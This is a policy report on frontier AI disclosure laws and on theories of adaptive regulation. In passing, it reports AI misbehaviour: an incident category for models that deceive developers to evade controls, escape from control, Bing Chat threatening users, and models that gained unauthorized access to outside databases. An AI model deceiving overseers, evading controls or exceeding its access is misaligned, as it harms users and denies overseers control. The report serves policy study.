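# Disclosure requirements for AI capabilities as a first step in adaptive regulation

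## What AI disclosure laws require and how they came about

AI disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to report what the models can do, how the companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong. California passed the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union imposes similar duties through the AI Act, a much broader law. The three state laws do not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Supporters see the reports as a way to gather evidence for setting such a standard later, while critics see them as a way to delay it.

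The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models learn from a very broad body of data and can then write, program, answer questions or operate software for purposes their developers never specified. Lawmakers decide which models are covered by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company can apply this test before it knows how capable the finished model will be. The three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25.

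Compute doesn't measure what a model can do, so developers also run capability evaluations. In a test of hacking ability, for example, evaluators give the model a practice computer system with known weaknesses and record whether it breaks in, how far it gets and how much help it needed. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because it may reflect poor tools or too little time rather than a lack of ability. Good testing also requires unusual access to the model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists what evaluators may need under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. They may need the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its earlier test results, and a version with few safeguards, since the refusals built into a public product can hide what the model is able to do.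 The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

The developer holds nearly all of this information. A government can subscribe to a released model and test it as any customer could, but a subscription doesn't give it access to unreleased models, the company's own test results or reports of near misses inside the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, does examine some models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the Trump White House began to consider some form of government review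 before release only after that. By then the company had already tested the model and decided how to release it.

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to a regulator. A safety rule governs the developer's conduct or its results, by setting a standard the model must meet, requiring a license, prohibiting something or creating a power to order a shutdown. Both are law and carry penalties. Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, according to the archived copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

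New York has enacted two versions of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The first, which the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". *California's SB 53*, a Future of Privacy Forum explainer that compares the two states' bills, puts the maximum penalties in that version at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the prohibition, keeps the reporting duties, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

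SB 53 does regulate conduct in one respect. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the act lets a company choose its own standards and methods but requires the company to follow them. A developer that skips a test it promised to run breaks the law, but the developer decides how much to promise. It can also change its commitments if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

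### The four usual duties

The statutes overlap heavily, though each uses its own names for the documents it requires. The other two states modeled their statutes on California's.

A safety framework, which the state laws call a frontier AI framework, is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. SB 53 requires "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish one and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, the risks of using models inside the company, and the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. AGORA's copy of the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries,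 or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

All frontier developers must publish a model report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Companies usually call this report a system card, while California calls it a transparency report. It must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

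Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential periodic risk report, which summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The reports are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can use a new model for their own research and coding well before they sell it, so a report published at release would come too late to warn anyone about that period.

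SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states require notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify as incidents. Three require harm to have already occurred: injury or death from stolen or altered model weights, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

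### From voluntary practice to statute

The model report is the oldest of these documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. They were worried about uneven accuracy, for example in software that analyzes faces, rather than catastrophe. Developers of large language models later expanded model cards into system cards, many of them very long, that include tests for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 reflects this history by allowing a developer to put the required information in "a system card or model card".

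Political pressure came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing models before release and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limitations. Anthropic published an early safety framework that September. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies (twenty, by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to adopt and publish such frameworks. Companies that ignored any of these promises risked little more than embarrassment.

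The first binding American disclosure requirement was in Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The reports went to officials and not to the public. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the requirement. The state laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

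California had meanwhile tried to go much further with SB 1047, a safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, the technical means to shut a model down, reasonable safeguards with outside audits before release, and a new state board for oversight. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

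Newsom then convened an expert group, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. In its final report of 17 June 2025, the group argued for a policy of "trust, but verify". Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations. The bill had until then been about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release on the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new provisions as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law.

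SB 53 kept changing as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to form, but the legislature removed them before the final vote. An earlier draft made any unauthorized access to model weights a reportable incident, while the final act counts only access that results in death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum also records that the final act dropped a proposed power for the attorney general to update its definitions. The Department of Technology now recommends changes, which only the legislature can make. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

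The largest companies were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where heavier bills failed and those that mirror industry practice became law. In the act's findings, the legislature states that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient across developers. The act adds a common minimum, penalties for false statements, and two channels for reporting to a state office, one for risks from internal use and one for incidents. Even if companies comply, officials may not get information they can use.

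### The laws as they stand

These laws take effect well after they are signed. The text of SB 53 gives no start date, but DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's published code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the whole article.

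Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit and safety framework requirements start a year later.

The EU's regime requires more than disclosure. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must also assess and manage the risks they find and meet a minimum goal for security against theft. Kodama and Chen note that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means.

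| Law | Start date | Developers covered | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
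| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| EU AI Act, safety duties for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | Developers of models deployed in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver | European Commission |

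The United States has no equivalent federal law as of December 2026. A June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. In July, House members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

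## Deciding whether disclosure should come before safety rules

A legislature worried about frontier models can impose a safety rule now, wait for better evidence before acting, or require developers to disclose what they know while it decides. California chose disclosure with SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed a bill with binding safeguards. Requiring disclosure first makes sense only if officials learn something from the reports that they would otherwise miss, and learn it before most of the harm has happened.

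### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can redirect a technology most easily while few depend on it, but at that stage they know too little about its harms to justify intervening. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly.

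*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that early knowledge about a technology is scarce because the technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build social and economic life around it. This limits what disclosure laws can reveal. A developer can test an unreleased model for hacking ability and report the score, but it can't report how millions of people will use the model, because they haven't done so yet.

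Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, building systems that are easy to control, and keeping several technical options open. He also warned that flexibility is generally expensive, in a passage that Croy (1996) reproduces in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

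Disclosure helps with the ignorance about a technology's effects that Collingridge's dilemma describes, but it does nothing to keep the technology easy to control later. After five years of excellent reports, a government could find that hospitals and banks depend on the models it wants to restrict.

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto described an AI version of the same problem. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report by 96 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but a society that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared if capabilities jump. To address this, the group proposes policies that generate evidence: public reporting by developers, access for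 outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, applies this reasoning to SB 53 and calls the act "a critical first step". It also reports that in the year after the act passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. Several of its writers also worked on the California Report, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent endorsements.

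### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that an owner can develop now or later but can never restore once it is developed. If the owner will learn more about the consequences, leaving the land alone has an extra value, because the owner can still choose to develop or preserve it with that information. They called this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

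Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, illustrate the value of waiting with a two-period example. Development pays a known amount in the first period. In the second, it brings either a gain, with probability *p*, or a loss of size *L*, with probability 1 − *p*, and the owner learns which at the start of that period. If development looks worthwhile on average, the quasi-option value of waiting is (1 − *p*) × *L*, the probability of the loss times the loss avoided. An owner who considers only the average outcome misses this value and develops too readily. If the first-period payoff is large enough, though, the owner should still develop at once.

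This argument can favor either side in AI regulation, because both harms and policy costs may be irreversible. The OECD's example of an irreversible cost is spending on equipment that has only one use. A safety rule that makes a laboratory rebuild its systems creates a similar cost, which is a reason to delay the rule. But publicly releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and that is a reason to start with restrictions and relax them later.

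It also matters whether the information can be obtained without development. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens whether or not development goes ahead, such as biologists studying the medicinal properties of wild plants, from learning that only development can provide, such as drilling exploratory wells to see whether there is oil off California. When development is the only way to learn, the case for doing some of it is stronger. Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly resemble the plant research, because developers can run them before release. Learning about effects on employment is closer to drilling the wells. Fisher and Hanemann add that someone usually has to spend money to get information. When test results are on a company's own servers, the government may also have to require the company to disclose them.

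### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30% chance that some danger from frontier models is real. If it is real and the government never regulates, society suffers 100 in harm. A safety rule costs 25 and stops all harm from the day it takes effect. A disclosure requirement costs 2 and shows, at the end of a learning period, whether the danger is real. If it is, 10 of the 100 in harm occurs during that period. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

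| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (30%) | Cost if it isn't (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then impose the rule | 10 + 25 = 35 | 25 | 28 |
| Require disclosure, then impose the rule if the danger is real | 2 + 10 + 25 = 37 | 2 | 12.5 |

Disclosing first costs half as much as acting now, because in seven cases out of ten the government never has to pay for the rule. The whole advantage comes from the information, since a government that waits and learns nothing pays 28, which is more than acting now costs. The information costs 2, and the government could pay up to 14.5 for it before acting now became cheaper.

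Acting now becomes the better choice if more than about 52 of the 100 in harm occurs during the learning period and everything else stays the same. A delayed rule may also cost more than an early one, as Collingridge warned. In this example, disclosing first remains the better choice unless the late rule costs more than about 67, which is more than two and a half times the original cost.

Disclosure may also fail to reveal the danger. If 10 of the 100 in harm falls in the learning period, disclosing first is worse than acting now when the reports reveal a real danger less than about 36% of the time. False alarms do less damage, since the reports would have to trigger the rule in about 71% of harmless cases to eliminate the advantage of disclosing first. Missed dangers do more because a government that hears nothing alarming becomes less worried. At the 36% break-even point, it could reasonably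 lower its estimate of the danger from 30% to about 22%. The expected remaining harm would then be about 19, less than the cost of the rule, so the government would leave the rule off and sometimes suffer the full 100.

The 36% minimum applies to the chance that the reports reveal a real danger and the legislature responds in time. If the reports reveal a real danger 60% of the time and the legislature responds in time in only half of those cases, the success rate is 30%, and the government should have imposed the rule at the start.

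Some experts would reject the example's 30% probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have written of the risk from human-level AI that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". That is a fair objection to insisting on 30%, but with the other figures unchanged, disclosing first is the cheapest option for any probability between about 3% and 66%. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore still agree on disclosing first, as long as they accept the rough costs and expect the reports to be informative.

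### Tobacco, energy and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on history. In their tobacco example, researchers produced strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Manufacturers confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. The first regulation followed two years later and put a single line on the packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release the evidence they held, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

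Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this case that companies know the most about their products and may distort what they know, so governments need both transparency and independent checks. But the case also complicates the argument for disclosure.

By 1964 the public evidence that smoking was harmful was already strong, and legislators responded by requiring a warning label, which is itself a form of disclosure. Weaker federal regulation then preempted states that wanted stricter rules. More information would have helped smokers, but legislators already knew enough to do more than they did.

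In the energy case, companies had private knowledge of the risk before any damage was visible. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and predicted a 25% increase in its concentration by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Since the harm lay decades ahead, only models could show it, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should count simulations and forecasts as evidence. Disclosure would have made it much harder for ExxonMobil to call the science speculative, though it would have added little to public knowledge of the climate, since academic scientists were reaching similar results.

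Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to warn that the chance to shape a technology doesn't last. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year and warned that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself onto 5% to 10% of all internet-connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but policymakers left the underlying weaknesses in place, and commercial growth then entrenched them. This history is better evidence for early safety rules than for disclosure, because experts had published the weaknesses years before Morris released his program.

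The three cases also can't show the downside of regulating a danger that turns out not to exist, because the danger in each was real. In the worked example, the danger turns out not to exist 70% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and some commenters on their draft pointed out that AI developers already publish safety reports and frameworks. They also give a more encouraging example, the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968. They think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

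### Whether demanding evidence causes delay

Calls for evidence can become a way to avoid acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that demands strong proof before regulating may never collect it. They print three unlabeled quotations urging caution and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's vetoed bill. The quotations are strikingly similar, but that doesn't settle much, since a person can ask for more evidence honestly and be right.

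Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about where the evidence comes from. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a run of successes can make people discount warnings. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before its last launch in 1986, when it exploded. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a warning from a guide for lawyers that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later be used against the company in court. A lack of documented harms is poor evidence of safety if it exists partly because companies benefit from not documenting them.

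Casper and colleagues therefore separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how developers do their work. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen measures that governments could adopt before agreeing on which risks are serious, including registration of frontier models, internal and third-party risk assessments, reports on use after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Some of these go beyond disclosure, because a company that must report a risk assessment must also carry one out.

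Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They called the article's proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and objected that five of its authors had industry ties it did not list.

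Five of the seventeen, including Bommasani, went on to work on the California Report, which answers much of the criticism. In it, Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence includes prediction and reasoning as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do extensive damage. They recommend specific ways to generate evidence, and their tobacco history covers the same delay tactics that worried Casper and colleagues. But they still want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. One of the calls for evidence that Casper and colleagues had quoted with concern was a venture capitalist's demand to understand marginal risk first.

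By mid-2025, both groups supported requiring disclosure immediately. They still disagreed about how much proof a safety rule needs, and passing a disclosure law doesn't resolve that disagreement, because a legislature can pass one and keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

### Objections to disclosure itself

Critics object to disclosure-first laws for opposite reasons. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes SB 53 because a developer that discloses a catastrophic risk has no duty to mitigate it. In the worked example, the government imposes the safety rule as soon as it learns that the danger is real. SB 53 has no such step, so the legislature would have to pass another law. If it never did, disclosing first would cost 32 in the example, more than doing nothing.

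Other critics think even the disclosure duties are a mistake. *AI Policy Contagion*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street, lists the California and New York frontier laws among the "misguided mandates" spreading between states. It recommends patience, existing consumer protection and civil rights law, and the courts, and would leave catastrophic risks to federal officials, who have more information and security clearances. The complaint about conflicting state laws supports a single federal requirement as much as it supports having none. Courts also mostly act after someone has been hurt, and in the tobacco case they took decades.

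Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers already produce much of the information for their own use, and Casper and colleagues add that the leading laboratories have publicly promised to carry out even the most burdensome items on their list. Casper and colleagues also address the fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. They agree that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers that heavier regulation is needed, and they see no good reason to keep citizens of a democracy from learning about what they consume.

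Not all supporters of free markets share R Street's view. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while the field lacks agreed standards for dangerous behavior. But Reason Foundation worries that the law could produce useless paperwork. Large developers must file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and unless the Office of Emergency Services analyzes the filings, the important ones could get lost among the rest. This is the most serious of the cost objections, because if nobody learns from the reports, the government will have delayed safety rules for no benefit. Reason Foundation also warns that such a failure could push legislators toward heavier regulation.

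### When each choice is best

Adopting safety rules now is best when the danger is probable, when much of the harm would arrive before officials could respond, or when developers' tests would probably miss it. The case is stronger if the harm would be permanent and the government could easily repeal the rules. There may be less time than SB 53's drafters assumed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that AI will soon be able to train more powerful successors, by some estimates as early as the summer of 2027. If those estimates are right, collecting annual reports for a few years before setting safety rules would take too long. The paper also reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

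Waiting without imposing any new requirements is best when the danger is very unlikely, or when outside researchers and ordinary users would discover it just as soon without required disclosure. The second condition is hard to meet for models that companies use internally before release, since outsiders can't examine them.

Requiring disclosure first is best in the wide range of cases where the danger is uncertain, a mistaken rule would be expensive, and the developer knows things that officials do not. It works only if the government can understand the reports and act on them before most of the harm occurs.

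A legislature can make a different choice for each danger. The international scientific report behind the "evidence dilemma" found established evidence of harm from AI-enabled scams and child sexual abuse material, so more disclosure would add little to the case for acting on them. It found unclear but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are better suited to disclosure. The incidents that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe suggest that the evidence on hacking, at least, is becoming established.

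## How regulation can be designed to learn

Requiring disclosure first helps a government only if it can learn from the reports and change the law in time. Scholars of regulation have worked for decades on how to build that ability into a law, mostly by studying schools, rivers, power stations and air pollution. Four of their approaches matter for frontier AI. Experimentalist regulation lets organizations pursue a shared goal in their own ways and compares the results. Planned adaptive regulation schedules reviews of a rule and funds the research those reviews will need. Responsive regulation has officials start with persuasion and become harsher if it fails. Management-based regulation requires each firm to write and follow its own safety plan.

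### The experimentalist cycle

Safety rules tend to outlive the conditions that produced them. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) attribute this to how agencies usually write them. Officials want to eliminate a hazard, producers reply that doing so would end production, and the two sides settle on a list of required equipment or a limit on emissions. Because the compromise was hard to reach, they seldom reopen it. Dorf and Sabel propose that the national government set goals, leave the methods to local bodies, and require those bodies to share what they learn. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) found a similar pattern across the European Union, in fields from telecommunications to drug approval, and described it as a cycle with four elements.

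The cycle begins with a broad goal and a provisional way to measure progress. Dorf and Sabel argue that if Congress wants safer roads, it shouldn't order states to raise the drinking age, because that assumes it already knows how to make roads safer. The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 replaced seven detailed laws with a duty to bring waters to "good status" by 2015, and left officials to work out how to measure it as they went along.

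Local bodies then choose their own methods. One state might try driver education while another requires safety devices in cars, but each has to give public reasons for its choice.

Participants then report their results and compare them with those of others, which Dorf and Sabel call benchmarking. This is hard because they need to find others in similar circumstances and agree on measures that cover aims they don't favor themselves. A prison service that cares most about punishment would still have to report on rehabilitation. If it says it can't achieve both, a similar service that does is an embarrassing counterexample. Dorf and Sabel don't expect the comparison to have laboratory precision, only to reveal a gap large enough to start a local argument about why others are doing better.

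Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle starts again. Sabel and Zeitlin treat the four elements as functions that different institutions can perform, so a law can have all four without a particular kind of committee.

Regulators can also turn comparisons into binding law, through what Dorf and Sabel call rolling best-practice rules. In one version, the regulator identifies the safest production method in use, and every other producer must match it within a grace period. In another, the worst performers have to improve by a deadline, which raises the minimum over time. A firm that finds a safer method gains an advantage, since its competitors must spend money to catch up. Tradable pollution permits instead encourage secrecy, because a firm that learns to pollute less can make more money by keeping the method to itself.

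In arguing for rolling rules, Dorf and Sabel assume that most hazards come from the same faults that cause waste, as when a leaking plant loses its own product while polluting a river. This is only partly true of AI. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is both hazardous and a bad product, so its developer already has reason to fix it. But a model's knowledge of virology can help both vaccine researchers and bioweapon makers, and the developer may lose customers by restricting it. For hazards that are inseparable from a product's usefulness, such as those of gasoline in cars, Dorf and Sabel suggest announcing that the best alternative available at some distant date will become the standard. This rewards the producer who makes the most progress, whereas a fixed target tempts every producer to do nothing and then claim that the target was impossible.

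Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalism becomes possible when policymakers recognize that they don't know how to reach their goals and no single party can impose its preferred solution. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second only in practice, because California can legislate without the developers' consent but would struggle to write a good test for dangerous capabilities without their help.

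### The penalty default

Firms and governments that expect to do badly in a comparison have reason to undermine it. Dorf and Sabel describe several ways they can do this. Poor performers can group themselves with others just as poor and claim that circumstances allow nothing better. They can also propose measures that conceal more than they reveal, or overwhelm outsiders with information that only insiders can interpret. Dorf and Sabel argue that obstruction fails in the long run if even a small group of participants wants to learn. The agency publishes that group's results, and dissatisfied citizens elsewhere use them to demand an explanation from their own officials. Those officials can show that the comparison is unfair only by releasing better information.

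That reply works best for public services, whose users know when they are unhappy. Users of an AI model usually can't tell whether its developer tested poorly whether it could help with biological weapons. Sabel and Zeitlin concede more broadly that peer review alone can become a formality or a show of favorable figures. Their main remedy is the penalty default.

The idea of a penalty default comes from a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. A default rule is the rule a court applies when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. Suppose a factory sends a broken machine part away for repair, the carrier delivers it late, and the factory stands idle for a week. If the default makes the carrier liable only for losses it could have foreseen, the factory has a reason to mention the likely shutdown in advance, and the two can then bargain over price and speed. If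 the carrier were liable for all losses, the factory could keep quiet. A penalty default is deliberately unattractive to the party with the information, so that it will disclose what it knows to escape the default.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend this from single contracts to continuing regulation. An authority threatens to impose a rule that everyone dislikes unless the parties exchange reliable information and work out something better. Their main example is the Florence Electricity Forum, which the EU set up in 1998 to open national electricity markets to one another. Twice a year it brought together regulators, ministries, network operators, traders and consumer groups. When talks stalled, the European Commission sometimes threatened to use its powers under competition law. The threat worked particularly well in the dispute over charges for sending electricity across borders, because the parties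 feared what an imposed rule might do to them.

The Commission couldn't have run the electricity market through competition law, which deals with cases one at a time and after the fact. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this is why the threat to use it worked. In their view, if an official could write a nearly adequate rule alone, companies would face an ordinary bargain and could calculate whether to accept it, whereas a plainly unworkable rule frightens them into cooperating. But a government may not dare to carry out such a damaging threat, and companies may guess this. The Commission's threat was more believable than a promise of future legislation would have been, because the Commission already had legal powers it could use.

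### A body that pools results

The US nuclear industry offers a closer model for AI than roads or schools do, because a single failure could be catastrophic. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Dorf and Sabel, plants send INPO reports of safety problems, and its staff separate harmless disruptions from dangerous ones. The staff then analyze what caused the dangerous ones and circulate the lessons to every plant.

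INPO then checks whether plants have acted on the lessons. An inspection team, with up to six experts on loan from other utilities, prepares for a week and then spends two weeks at the plant, working twelve-hour days. The findings go to the utility's chief executive and board, so that managers lower down can't soften them. Once a year INPO ranks all the plants in front of the assembled chief executives. It can't fine anyone, but it can suspend a utility's membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, receives INPO's evaluations and keeps the power to make rules.

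Rapid emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80% between 1980 and 1990, and activations of safety systems fell by 60% between 1985 and 1990. Dorf and Sabel call the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) an unqualified success on these measures. The figures don't separate INPO's effect from that of the federal regulator, which also tightened its requirements after the Three Mile Island accident. But the nuclear industry pooled embarrassing information for a decade without its safety record deteriorating, and no one can yet demonstrate the same for the AI industry.

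American utilities in those years mostly had regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost little by telling one in Georgia about a faulty valve. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, so an AI equivalent of INPO would probably need the state to compel reports, or at least to hold them. INPO could rely instead on the utilities' shared fear that another accident would ruin them all.

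### Planned reviews, escalating penalties and company plans

Experimentalists want regulated bodies to learn from one another, whereas planned adaptive regulation makes the government responsible for learning and ties it to a date or a procedure. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term only when there is a prior commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that reconsideration. McCray and colleagues collected 32 US initiatives for revising existing rules and found that only five qualified. Six of those they rejected were promises of reviews every two, three or five years, which they couldn't confirm had been kept. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff couldn't recall anyone using the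 studies to change those rules.

The program for air pollution standards was the best of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each standard every five years. Agency staff summarize the research, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. For fine particles, Congress also funded research for upcoming reviews, with a ten-year plan to fill the main gaps. The standard changed three times after 1980, as researchers learned that smaller particles were the most dangerous. The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues still regard the program as a model, and changing a standard does seem more important than reviewing it on time.

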